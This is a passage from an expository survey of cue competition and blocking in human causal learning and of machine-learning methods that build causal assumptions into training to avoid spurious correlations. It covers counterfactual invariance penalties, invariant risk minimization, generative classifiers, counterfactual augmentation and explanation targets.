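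Their third experiment therefore used a situation that students knew little about. The cues were buttons in a bank. In one version of the story, the buttons might switch on an alarm, and in the other, they lit up to show that it was on. All 24 students rated how well each button predicted whether the alarm was on. Those who saw the buttons as causes showed blocking, whereas those who saw them as indicators showed no significant difference between the original button and the redundant one. The effect of the story was again significant.

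### The dispute over replication

In *Causal order does not affect cue selection in human associative learning*, Shanks and Lopez (1996) argued that these experiments could not measure blocking properly. Participants had seen the first cue in many more trials than the redundant one, so they might have rated it higher even without competition. The crucial null result for symptoms also came from 12 people. In the first experiment, the symptom group had rated weight about 30% below skin, a difference a larger sample might have confirmed.

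In a replacement experiment, 64 students predicted either allergic reactions from foods or diseases from symptoms. Each target cue always appeared with a companion cue. For some targets, the companion predicted the same outcome when it appeared alone. For others, the companion predicted no outcome alone. If cues compete, the first kind of target should get lower ratings, and it did, averaging 49.7 out of 100 against 75.2 for the second. Causal direction made no significant difference. The effect also appeared when the symptoms were just letters, so students could have used little outside knowledge about their causes.

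Waldmann and Holyoak pointed out to Shanks and Lopez that causal-model theory could also explain this result. When the companion alone also indicated the disease, the target symptom was missing from half the patients with that disease, so its ΔP was 0.5, compared with 1 for the other kind of target. In a later experiment, Shanks and Lopez added cases to make ΔP 0.5 for both. The 52 students, who all worked from symptoms to diseases, still rated the target with the predictive companion lower, at 58.2 against 66.6 (p < 0.01).

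This smaller difference is the strongest result for the associative account. Waldmann (2000), in *Competition Among Causes But Not Effects in Predictive and Diagnostic Learning*, questioned whether the stories had conveyed a clear causal direction and whether the rating question had measured causal knowledge. Participants had rated how strongly each cue was "associated" with each outcome, a word that could mean several things. But a diagnostic reading of the question doesn't explain the difference, because both targets appeared only in patients with the relevant disease. In the first two experiments, all participants also described the intended causal direction correctly when asked afterwards.

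Waldmann also objected that Shanks and Lopez had not manipulated the causal role of the cues. This is true of their second and third experiments, which used only the effect-to-cause direction, but their first experiment compared both directions. Cobos and colleagues (2002) later varied causal direction and the order of events separately, and found that the order affected people's judgements but causal direction did not.

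Waldmann's new experiment dealt with the unequal number of trials. Twenty-four students imagined a box with four lights on the front and one on the back. The front lights either had switches that might turn on the back light or came on because of it. Participants first learned that one front light predicted the back light, while the display marked the state of the other three as unknown. That light then appeared with a second, redundant light, and the remaining two appeared together as a new pair. The fair comparison is between the redundant light and the lights in the new pair, because participants had seen all three equally often.

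When the front lights were causes, 9 of 12 participants rated the redundant light below the new pair. The earlier arithmetic gives the same ordering, with 0.1 for the redundant light and 0.53 for each light in the pair. When the front lights were effects, every participant gave all four lights the same rating, and all but one gave them the maximum of 100. Low statistical power cannot easily explain this result, because no participant rated any light differently from the others.

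In another of Waldmann's experiments, this result depended on what the first phase showed about the redundant substance. Thirty students learned to diagnose a blood disease in animals from substances that the disease might produce. When the first phase did not mention the redundant substance, students later rated it about as highly as the original one. When the first phase showed that it was absent, they initially rated it lower. Students apparently assumed that an unmentioned substance had been present all along, since a disease is unlikely to gain a new effect partway through.

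Shanks and Lopez had suspected that participants made this assumption about the indicator lights in the bank, and considered it a confound caused by a flaw in the cover story. Waldmann largely agreed about what participants might have inferred, but considered the inference part of the effect because it followed from believing that the lights had a common cause.

In 2005, Waldmann and Walker reported three more experiments in which people distinguished predictive from diagnostic learning, and did so best when the task was undemanding and the causal story was convincing. This could explain much of the disagreement. Waldmann's light-box experiment had 18 trials, whereas participants in Shanks and Lopez's first experiment had to learn ten kinds of trial and six outcomes over 120 trials. However, researchers could use this explanation to dismiss almost any failure to find the effect unless they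 specify in advance how demanding a task must be for the effect to disappear.

Thorwart and Livesey (2016), in *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes*, agreed that the 1992 experiments lacked the control cues needed to measure blocking. They also noted that later experiments had replicated the effect of the causal story, with some exceptions. The evidence supports the claim that people can draw different conclusions from the same trials when a story reverses the causal direction, but not that they do so whenever they understand the story.

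### Could a network learn in the causal direction?

An associative network can reproduce the asymmetry if its designer uses causes as inputs and effects as outputs. Van Hamme, Kao and Wasserman pointed out in 1993 that cues compete under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but outcomes of the same cue do not, because each outcome has its own prediction error. If the disease is the input and the symptoms are separate outputs, the network learns the link between the disease and weight loss as quickly as it would if pale skin had never appeared.

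With this arrangement, the network cannot make a diagnosis by its ordinary operation, because it takes the disease as its input, while participants see the symptoms first and have to name the disease. It would need an extra procedure for reasoning from symptoms to disease, such as the probability calculations above. *A Bayesian Network Model of Causal Learning* (1998) instead proposed a probabilistic model and applied it to cue competition. Waldmann and Holyoak had already suggested wiring a network from causes to effects, but they regarded such a network as a version of their own theory.

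Shanks and Lopez also proposed that people might run two networks in parallel, one in each direction. This would explain the first of the 1992 experiments, in which participants learned from symptoms to disease but answered questions about the disease's effects. Waldmann replied that it could not explain the bank alarm experiment, where both the learning and the questions ran from effects to cause, so the network for that direction should have produced blocking. His argument relies on the 1992 null result that Shanks and Lopez disputed, although his light-box experiment later found the same result with a better comparison.

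### Other assumptions that change blocking

A statement about how causes combine can also affect blocking, even if it doesn't change the direction of causation. Suppose a patient has an allergic reaction of strength 10 after eating food A, and another of strength 10 after eating A and X together. What this implies about X depends on two further assumptions.

| Do the effects of foods add up? | Strongest possible reaction | What follows about X |
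|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20 | X does not cause a reaction |
| Yes | 10 | Nothing, because a stronger reaction was impossible |
| No | 20 | Nothing, because a second cause need not strengthen the reaction |

A participant can logically rule X out only in the first row. If X caused a reaction, A and X together would have produced a stronger one than A alone. This inference assumes that effects add up, which psychologists call additivity. It also depends on maximality, or whether the outcome is already as strong as it can be. In the 1992 experiments, the outcomes either occurred or did not, and the first cue already predicted them perfectly. The outcomes were therefore at their maximum, as in the second row, which fits the participants' uncertainty about weight.

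Tom Beckers, Jan De Houwer and colleagues tested both assumptions. *Selectivity in associative learning*, a review by Boddez, Haesen and colleagues (2014), reports that blocking was stronger when participants learned that effects add up and weaker when they learned that effects do not. It was also stronger when the first cue produced an outcome below the maximum. The Rescorla–Wagner rule has additivity built in, so it cannot incorporate an instruction that effects do not add.

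De Houwer, Beckers and colleagues also varied whether cues were causes at all. Participants watched abstract symbols appear before a tank either exploded or survived. Some participants believed the symbols were weapons firing at the tank, and others believed they were indicator lights. Blocking appeared only when participants believed the symbols were weapons. Another study, with a story about predicting rain, found a similar difference in children aged four and eight.

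Participants may also infer a causal structure that the experimenter did not intend. In *Inhibitory Learning with Bidirectional Outcomes* (Chow, Lee and Lovibond, 2023), participants learned that one food raised a patient's hormone level, but that the level stayed the same when the patient ate a second food with it. The second food might block the action of the first, or it might lower the hormone level by itself. Participants chose different explanations after the same training.

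The researchers then paired the second food with a new one, and the hormone level fell after the pairing. The second food blocked learning about the new one, most strongly among participants who believed that the second food lowered the level by itself and so already had an explanation for the fall. Because participants formed these beliefs themselves, the comparison is weaker evidence of causation than a comparison between randomly assigned cover stories.

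### Whether instructions change learning or only the answer

Boddez and colleagues divide cue competition into three stages. People may learn less about the redundant cue (encoding), what they learned may be lost or altered before the test (retention), or they may remember the cue's relation to the outcome but still rate the cue low (performance). An instruction given at the start could act at any of these stages, and a rating at the end does not show which.

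Some evidence suggests that blocking occurs at encoding, while people are learning about the cues. Eye-tracking studies found that people spend less time looking at a blocked cue as training continues. A demanding second task also weakened blocking, in one study even when participants performed it only during training. This suggests that blocking in people takes effort during learning, as reasoning about causes would, though other effortful processes could produce the same result.

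The first two 1992 experiments suggest that the final question matters too. The symptom groups had the same story and trials, yet their ratings for weight and skin were much closer when they were asked about the effects of the disease than when they were asked how well each feature predicted it. This would happen if participants had learned the same link and used it in different directions. Shanks and Lopez offered another explanation for the first experiment, in which the question changed what participants encoded. Because participants knew beforehand that they would have to judge effects, they might have mentally reversed each trial after learning the answer, putting the disease before its symptoms.

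Waldmann's experiment with the unmentioned substance is just as hard to assign to one stage. Students who assumed the substance had been present earlier could have revised their memory of the first phase when the substance appeared, or they could have made the inference only when asked for a rating.

Thorwart and Livesey describe three ways instructions could influence associative learning without replacing it. Instructions could change how the learner represents the cues, change how it turns an expectation into an answer, or contribute directly to the expectation. The third would also change learning, because the prediction error depends on what the learner expects. A participant told that a food is dangerous would be less surprised by an allergic reaction, and so might learn less about other foods in the same meal.

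Greenaway and Livesey (2020), in *Can We Set Aside Previous Experience in a Familiar Causal Scenario?*, tested memory and causal judgement separately. They paired foods that people moderately associate with allergies with foods that have a strong or weak association. They told half of the 124 participants to use their knowledge of allergies and the other half to ignore it. After training, participants recalled which reaction had followed each food and rated whether the food had caused a reaction.

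Participants could set aside their knowledge when rating causes, but both groups still had poorer memory for what followed a food if its partner was highly allergenic. The experiment shows that a statement can change people's causal judgements without removing competition from their memory. Because the instructions concerned prior knowledge instead of causal direction, it does not show at which stage Waldmann and Holyoak's stories had their effect.

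Greenaway and Livesey also varied whether the reaction was typical of the highly allergenic food, such as a stomach ache after milk, or unexpected, such as a rash. If prediction error were responsible, typical reactions should have impaired memory for the other food more than unexpected reactions did. The type of reaction made little difference, so they concluded that the highly allergenic foods had probably drawn attention away from the foods paired with them.

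## Causal assumptions built into the training procedure

A network that starts from random weights cannot be told the causal direction in words, as a person reading a cover story can, so its designer has to build the assumption into training. The designer can add a penalty to the objective, add edited examples, or reverse the task so that the network predicts the cues from the label. The designer first has to decide which correlations the network should not use, and language researchers disagree about how to decide this.

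### Whether every single-word correlation is spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argued that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. The word "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They use the term "competency problem" for a task in which no word is informative on its own. If y is a yes/no label and xᵢ is 1 when word i is present, this means

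P(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 0.5 for every i

Real datasets depart from this, partly because the people who write or choose the examples have habits. Gardner and colleagues modelled a habit as a kind of rejection. A person draws an example from a balanced collection and, if word i appears with label 0, discards it with probability rᵢ and draws again. In the resulting dataset,

P(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 1 / (2 − rᵢ)

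If the person discards half of these examples, the word appears with label 1 two-thirds of the time. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change that share, but it makes small biases easier to detect. A word that appears with label 1 55% of the time is one standard error from an even split after 100 occurrences and ten standard errors from it after 10,000.

Gardner and colleagues ran this test on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A very large number of words failed, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "near". They then gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when given the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than when given the 50 least associated with it. Single words are unnatural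 inputs, so the model may treat the same words differently in full sentences.

By this definition, "delicious" is as spurious in a restaurant review as the name of the dish. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that the definition conflates two properties. A feature is informative if it helps predict the label on its own. The label is invariant to a feature if changing that feature alone would leave the label the same. A researcher can measure informativeness from the data, but needs a causal model to assess invariance.

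Eisenstein's example is a small artificial grammar. Each sentence names a food, then has a linking phrase such as "was" or "was not", then an adjective. Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, but only 20% of those about sushi. The food then helps predict the label, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would not change what a sentence says about quality. Reviewers with different tastes could easily reverse the correlation. "Delicious" also helps predict the label, but its relation to the label would change only if the word changed its meaning.

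A word can also affect a sentence's sentiment without being informative alone. If half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones use "was not", neither the linking phrase nor the adjective is informative alone, although changing either one reverses the sentiment. LaBonte and Muthukumar used this exclusive-or pattern as their core feature. In Eisenstein's grammar, every word becomes uninformative only when the frequencies balance exactly, and a larger grammar would need more of these exact balances.

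Invariance doesn't settle every case either. Researchers first worried about these correlations partly because models treated the word "not" as a sign of contradiction. But in the toy grammar, sentiment depends on the negation just as it does on the adjective, so neither property explains why only the negation should be suspect.

The disagreement is partly about aims. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting real film reviews, but they do not want a machine to pass a test of understanding by relying on it. Eisenstein's distinction is more useful to a developer whose model will be used on new data, because it separates correlations that are likely to reverse from those likely to last.

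### Labels that cause the text and text that causes the label

A classifier predicts the label from the input, even when the label caused the input. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call this anticausal prediction, and call prediction causal when the input causes the label. Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

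They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect stays the same when the cause becomes more or less common. Take the symptom from the previous section, which occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. When one person in ten has the disease, the symptom raises its probability to 0.47. If an outbreak spreads the disease to half the population, the same symptom raises it to

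0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05) ≈ 0.89

The rule for inferring the disease from the symptom has changed, although the disease produces the symptom exactly as often as before. For anticausal problems, Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend first learning how the label produces the input, then using Bayes' rule to infer the label from the input.

With text, the causal direction depends on how the data was collected. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) classifies review sentiment as anticausal. That fits a guest who chooses a star rating and then writes a review to explain it, but not the first hotel example, in which an annotator read each finished review and labeled it. Eisenstein notes that researchers could often frame the same task in either direction.

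*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) urges researchers to record the causal direction when they collect language data. For machine translation, it also suggests marking effect-to-cause examples with an input prefix that a model could learn to use.

### A different constraint for each graph

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the causal direction into a training penalty. Let Z be a nuisance, something that may affect the text but should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre. Write X(z) for the review as it would have been if the genre had been z. A prediction f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

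f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

A developer cannot directly check whether a model's prediction would stay the same if a review were about a different genre, because nobody observes the same review written about two genres. But an invariant prediction has statistical consequences that appear in ordinary data, and these depend on the causal graph.

| How the data arose | What an invariant prediction must satisfy |
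|---|---|
| The label causes the text | f is independent of Z given Y |
| The text causes the label; Z and Y may share a common cause, without selection | f is independent of Z |
| The text causes the label; selection may link Z and Y, without a common cause, and the association is purely spurious | f is independent of Z given Y |

Star ratings are an example of the first row. Fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than fans of horror films, so genre and rating are correlated. An invariant prediction relies on parts of the text that genre does not affect, such as general praise. Praise will still be more common in reviews of romantic comedies because their ratings are higher, but it is not correlated with genre among reviews with the same rating.

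For the second row, suppose the label is whether readers voted a review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. Product type is a common cause if book reviewers are more cheerful and book buyers vote "helpful" more readily. A review's level of detail can affect the votes without depending on sentiment, so it should be independent of Z overall. But detail and sentiment are correlated among reviews voted helpful, because a helpful review that lacks detail is more likely to be about a book, and therefore more likely to be cheerful. This effect, called explaining away, makes the conditional constraint wrong for this graph.

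Selection means that an example enters the dataset only if it meets a condition that depends on both Z and Y. For instance, a collection might include only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films might attract that many only if they are excellent. In the third row, the relevant text is then linked to Z only through the label, so comparing examples with the same label removes the link. "Purely spurious" means that, given Z and the parts of the text that Z does not affect, the rest of the text provides no further information about the label.

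Selection may also have shaped the correlations that large language models learn. In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin (2024) gave models from BERT to GPT-3.5 sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", which contain no clue to the person's gender. The models' preference between male and female pronouns still varied with the date and the place. McMilin proposes that gender affected access to resources, and so the chance of appearing in sources such as Wikipedia, more in some periods and places than in others. This remains a hypothesis, because McMilin could not inspect most of the models' training data.

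To apply a constraint, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary objective:

L + λD

D measures the distance between the model's predictions for Z = 0 and its predictions for Z = 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The marginal version compares all the predictions at once, while the conditional version compares them within each label and adds the results. Both versions need training examples annotated with Z or a proxy for it.

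A model can satisfy the right constraint without being invariant, because the constraint applies to whole distributions and the model's predictions could depend on genre in ways that cancel out across reviews. The constraint can also fail if the graph omits a common cause of Z and the text. If the useful parts of the text are correlated with Z for some other reason, the penalty makes the model discard more than it should.

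Under further conditions, the invariant predictor that does best in training is also the best invariant predictor in a new domain. The causal graph and the overall frequency of each label must stay the same, but the association between Z and Y may change. When text causes the label and there is a common cause, the theorem also requires the effects of the text and the common cause to add together. Even then, invariance can exclude useful information. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful as a result, but a predictor invariant to sentiment cannot use that connection.

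### What the wrong constraint costs

Suppose the pizza and sushi sentences come from reviewers who chose a rating before they wrote, so the conditional constraint applies. The dataset has 100 reviews of each food, and 80 of the pizza reviews and 20 of the sushi reviews are positive. A perfect classifier predicts "positive" for every positive review and no negative one, whatever the food, so it satisfies the conditional constraint. But it violates the marginal constraint because it predicts "positive" for 80% of the pizza reviews and 20% of the sushi reviews.

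Now force the classifier to give the positive label to the same share r of each group. Its error rate on pizza is at least |0.8 − r|, because that is how far its share of positive answers is from the truth, and on sushi it is at least |r − 0.2|. Since the groups are equal in size, the overall error is at least

½(|0.8 − r| + |r − 0.2|) ≥ ½(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3

With r = 0.5, even the best such classifier labels 30 good pizza reviews negative and 30 bad sushi reviews positive. With r = 0.8, it can label every pizza review correctly but makes 60 errors on sushi. Either way, it makes 60 errors in 200 reviews.

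Fairness researchers call the marginal constraint demographic parity and the conditional constraint equalized odds. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) gives the corresponding result that, under demographic parity, at least one group has an error of at least half the difference in base rates, which is 0.3 here. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a lower bound on the groups' joint error that rises as the learned features hide group membership more completely.

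A cautious designer might think of imposing both constraints. Let t be the share of positive reviews that the classifier calls positive, and u the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. The conditional constraint makes t and u the same for both foods, and the marginal constraint then requires

0.8t + 0.2u = 0.2t + 0.8u

so t = u. The classifier is now as likely to call a bad review positive as a good one. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a general version for learned features, in which removing group information both overall and within each outcome class removes all predictive signal whenever base rates differ.

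A 30% loss doesn't by itself show that the marginal constraint is wrong. If the second row of the table described the data, the core feature would have the same distribution in both groups, so no rule based on that feature alone could get below 30% error on these labels. A classifier with fewer errors would have to use the group, and could fail if the association between group and label reversed. The designer needs the causal graph to tell these two cases apart.

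Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, on Amazon reviews. In one test, they made the spelling of "the" and "a" correlate with the review score. In this anticausal task, swapping the spellings changed only 1.4% of the model's predicted labels with the conditional penalty. The swap changed 2.8% with the best marginal penalty, and penalties strong enough to make the predictions stable greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

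The mismatch was more harmful in another anticausal task, predicting whether a product was clothing. There, the marginal penalty made the model *more* sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives. In the causal task of predicting helpfulness votes, the marginal penalty was the right one and gave the best results when the correlation changed. The model without a penalty did worse than chance in the domain where the correlation had shifted furthest.

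The same pattern appeared in MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, whose annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to match it. Negation words predicted the contradiction label. The conditional penalty, the right one for this data, greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, while the marginal penalty did no better than training without a penalty. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every example the same label.

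### Invariant risk minimization

In 2019, Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced invariant risk minimization, an earlier method that tried to find the stable features without a record of the nuisance. It uses data from several environments, such as different websites, and looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment.

Suppose tone matches the label in 75% of reviews on each of two sites, while breakfast matches it in 90% on one site and 80% on the other. A classifier based on tone should be 75% confident on both sites. One based on breakfast should be 90% confident on the first site and 80% on the second, so no single version is best for both. The method would therefore choose tone, even though breakfast predicts the label better on both sites.

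But it can detect a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the label differs between environments. If breakfast matched the label in 90% of reviews on both sites, it would pass the test. Unstable features can also cancel each other out. Suppose a mention of parking matches the label in 80% of reviews on the first site and 90% on the second, independently of breakfast once the label is known. If a model counts the two mentions, the relation between count and label is the same on both sites. The model would be right 85% of the time, more often than a model that uses tone, even though both of its features are spurious. A third site could expose this combination, but with many spurious features, many other combinations could still go undetected.

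Causal direction is a further difficulty. Veitch and colleagues explain that work in this tradition usually assumes that the input contains both causes and effects of the label, and tries to predict from the causes alone. When a reviewer's rating causes the text, the text contains no causes of the rating. Their own theory allows stable performance in this setting, but the invariant-risk framework does not. Researchers still cite invariant learning as one approach to countering shortcuts, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) do in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*

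### Predicting the cues from the label

If the label is the input and the cues are the outputs, the cues no longer share the prediction error that makes them compete. Let Wᵢ be the weight from the label y to cue xᵢ. For squared error, gradient descent gives

ΔWᵢ = αᵢ (xᵢ − Wᵢy) y

This equation does not include the other cues. If the learning rates are again 0.4 and 0.1, and the label and both cues equal 1, the first weight rises to 0.4, 0.64 and 0.784 over the first three trials, and the second to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271. Both weights approach 1, instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Training the first cue beforehand would not affect the second, so there is neither overshadowing nor blocking.

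To classify a review, the model then selects the label under which the observed cues are more probable. After training on the hotel reviews, it associates label 1 with both cues and label 0 with neither. A complaint about breakfast has one cue and lacks the other, so it differs from each pattern by one cue. If the two kinds of mismatch are equally unlikely under the model, the labels tie. The ordinary linear learner gave this review a score of 0.8 and classified it as favourable. Reversing the task removes the noticeable cue's advantage, but it does not make tone the core feature, because nothing in the data or the procedure gives tone priority over the other cue.

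Statisticians call this kind of model a generative classifier because it learns how each class generates inputs, P(x | y), whereas a discriminative classifier learns P(y | x) directly. According to *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), earlier theory had established that generative models learn faster from small samples, but discriminative models reach a lower error with enough data.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested the idea with modern networks. For text, they put the label at the start of each example and trained a transformer to predict the words that followed. To classify a new text, they ran the model once with each label and chose the label that made the text most probable. For images, they trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture, and chose the label that gave the smallest denoising error.

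| Test | Standard classifier | Best other discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour, with few blond men (CelebA) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Cell slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images from a later period (FMoW) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

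*Accuracy on the worst-performing group, or in the new domain for Camelyon17.*

The generative classifier did best on all five, though it barely beat the best alternative on hair colour. The image comparisons also used different kinds of network, and the diffusion model was much larger than the standard classifier, although making the standard classifier bigger did not improve its performance.

A more controlled comparison used one transformer on CivilComments and changed only what it predicted. When it was trained to predict the label from the comment, its worst-group accuracy was 35.7%. Training it to predict the comment's words as well, with the label still at the end, gave 35.4%. Moving the label to the start raised worst-group accuracy to 61.4%, but overall accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. Predicting the text therefore helped the worst group only when the model could use the label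 to do it.

Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to weaker gradient starvation. In their measurements, the gradient from examples the shortcut fits soon vanished in the discriminative model but stayed large in the generative model, which always had more of the text to predict.

They also tested linear classifiers on artificial data with a core feature, a spurious feature and over a thousand noise inputs. The generative classifier put almost no weight on the spurious feature after 16 examples, while the discriminative one needed thousands. But when they made the core feature vary four times as much within each class, the generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one on both ordinary and shifted data. It puts more weight on features that vary little within a class, which helps only if the core feature is one of them.

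### Whether the advantage survives in deep networks

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, objected that the linear comparison favoured the generative side. The generative method in that comparison has an exact solution suited to this kind of artificial data, while the discriminative method learns gradually. They instead used gradient descent to train two small networks (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on similar data, in which the spurious feature matched the label in 90% of examples.

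The discriminative network had better overall and worst-group accuracy than the generative network at every dataset size tested. Adding noise inputs hardly affected the discriminative network but reduced the generative network's accuracy almost to chance. A comparison between two small transformers gave the same ranking.

One experiment used film reviews rewritten in the style of either Gen Z slang or Shakespeare. In the most extreme version, the style matched the sentiment in 90% of training examples. BERT and a generative version of GPT-2 both had an overall accuracy of about 90%, but on the worst combination of style and sentiment, BERT got about 27% right and GPT-2 almost none. The two models also differ in design and pretraining, so this result is weaker evidence about the direction of prediction.

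Their CivilComments results conflict with those of Li and colleagues on the same dataset.

| Model | 3.3 million parameters | 30.3 million | 120.4 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, predicts the label | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label before the text | 0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label after the text | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

*Worst-group accuracy in Kasa and colleagues' experiments on CivilComments.*

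Li and colleagues had found a large benefit from putting the label first. Here, GPT-2 did worse than BERT at every size when the label came first, and putting the label last gave the best result at the two middle sizes.

The model that scored 0% probably called every comment harmless rather than relying on a shortcut. Its overall accuracy of 88.6% and F1 score of 0.833 are exactly what that would produce when 88.6% of comments are harmless. The other differences may partly reflect how readily each model calls a comment toxic. Because most comments are harmless, a model that flags more of them can lose overall accuracy while doing better on its worst group. Li and colleagues chose their models by an accuracy measure that gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight. Kasa and colleagues chose theirs by a score dominated by the larger class, and their generative models had much higher overall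 accuracy than Li and colleagues' model. Kasa and colleagues also used a single random seed for their language experiments, so some of the difference may be chance.

The linear argument does not fully carry over to deep networks. Each cue still has its own error, but the errors now adjust shared hidden layers, so learning to predict one cue can change the prediction of another. The network must also use capacity to model every part of the input, including parts unrelated to the label. The evidence supports a benefit on some datasets, but not general protection against shortcut learning. Generative classification also takes more compute to run, because the model has to score the whole input once for each possible label.

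### Editing the examples

Causal assumptions can also enter through the training examples. In counterfactual augmentation, annotators change one aspect of an existing example, decide whether the label should change too, and add the result to the training set.

Suppose that in a set of 100 hotel reviews, every positive review mentions breakfast and no negative one does. Annotators reverse the tone of each review, leave any mention of breakfast in place, and add the edited copies to the originals. If they assume that tone determines the label, they also reverse the labels of the copies. A rule based on tone then classifies all 200 reviews correctly, and a rule based on breakfast only 100. If they instead assume that the label records whether a review discusses food, they make the same edits but keep the labels, and the two scores are swapped. The causal assumption therefore lies entirely in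 whether they change the labels.

Researchers began using counterfactually edited text widely around 2020, with mixed results. Huang, Liu and Bowman reported in 2020 that adding counterfactual edits to SNLI did not improve generalisation compared with training on unaugmented data. Veitch and colleagues also warn that counterfactual examples are hard to obtain for many language tasks.

Gardner and colleagues analysed when edits remove correlations between single words and labels. Under strong assumptions about independence, the edits should in practice reverse the label about half the time for each word annotators change. If annotators always replace "amazing" with "awful" and reverse the label, for example, "awful" still predicts a bad review. In edited questions from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the median reversal rate was 43%, and most of the correlations disappeared.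 In edited film reviews from IMDb, every edit reversed the label, and the correlations remained much the same.

By Eisenstein's distinction, the IMDb result is not necessarily a failure, since changing "amazing" to "awful" should change the label. The words that annotators leave alone, such as an actor's name, matter more. If each original stays in the training set beside its edited version, the name appears equally often with both labels. Annotators can still introduce new correlations through their own habits, for example by always using the same few words to make a review negative.

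Recent image methods generate the altered examples automatically. Chen and colleagues look for the regions of a picture whose removal moves the model towards a competing class, such as from "goose" to "coot". They replace those regions with blurred or averaged colour and keep the original label. Training on these images raised the accuracy of one pretrained image model by 5.70% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and by 18.04% on a version of artworks and other renditions.

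The method makes a weaker causal assumption than a human editor does. It assumes that what remains visible is enough to identify the object, but it does not specify which cues are core. It also checks that the altered picture keeps its original meaning. Without this check, the hidden region could contain all of the bird, and training the network to answer "goose" anyway would teach it to rely on the background.

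## Explanations attached to training examples

A developer can also leave every hotel review and label unchanged and attach a reason to each label, such as "favourable, because the guest calls the room spotless". The reason can be a target, which the network is trained to produce, or an input, which is extra text available to the network before it predicts the label. An instruction that describes the spurious correlation is also an input, but it is usually the same for every example. The difference between targets and inputs matters most when the core and spurious features always occur together, because the network may then ignore a reason given as an input without making any errors. If the reason is a target, ignoring it causes errors that training penalises.

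### Explanations as targets

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tested explanations as training targets for agents, which are networks that choose actions. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, so they received a reward for succeeding instead of a label for each answer. Each agent entered a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. In the basic task, one object was unique in a single respect, such as its colour, but shared each of its other features with another object, so the agent had to compare all four.

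During training, the agents also had to produce short sentences. When an agent stood beside an object, the correct sentence described the object's colour, texture, shape and position. After the agent made a choice, it gave the reason for the result, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agents started with no knowledge of language and never received the sentences as input, so they did not need them at test time. In a two-dimensional world, agents trained with explanations solved 91% of the tasks, compared with 62% for agents trained without them. In a three-dimensional world, the figures were 93% and 30%.

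Lampinen and colleagues then made the task ambiguous. In every training room, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by using any of the three. In the test rooms, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature. Some agents trained without explanations, and the others received explanations that mentioned only one feature throughout training.

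| Feature | Agents without explanations that chose by it | Agents with explanations about it that chose by it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

*Average share of test choices, from three training runs per condition.*

Agents trained without explanations favoured colour, the easiest feature to extract. Adding explanations changed this preference, even though the rooms and rewards were the same in every condition.

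### Why a target is hard to ignore

The agent's objective had a part for reward, L_R, and a part for errors in the explanation, L_E:

L = L_R + λL_E

The weight λ was only about 0.03 in this experiment. Both parts depend on the same hidden layers. If h is the activity in those layers, the slope of the objective is

∂L/∂h = ∂L_R/∂h + λ ∂L_E/∂h

An agent that already finds the correct object by its colour has little reward left to gain, so the first term is close to zero, much as in gradient starvation. But colours and shapes recombine between rooms, so knowing that an object is red does not help the agent name its shape. If the 11 shapes are equally common, a network that represents only colour has an average loss of at least ln 11 ≈ 2.4 on the word for the shape. The second term therefore keeps changing the hidden layers until they represent shape.

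By this argument, the network must represent shape, but the part of it that selects actions could still rely on colour. Two details of the experiment may explain why it usually did not. First, to explain a correct choice, the agent had to compare the objects' shapes and find that the chosen one was unique, and choosing by shape requires the same comparison. Second, in the basic task, agents learned to produce the explanations well before they mastered the choices. If the same happened in the ambiguous task, the agents already had a usable representation of shape while they were still learning how to earn rewards.

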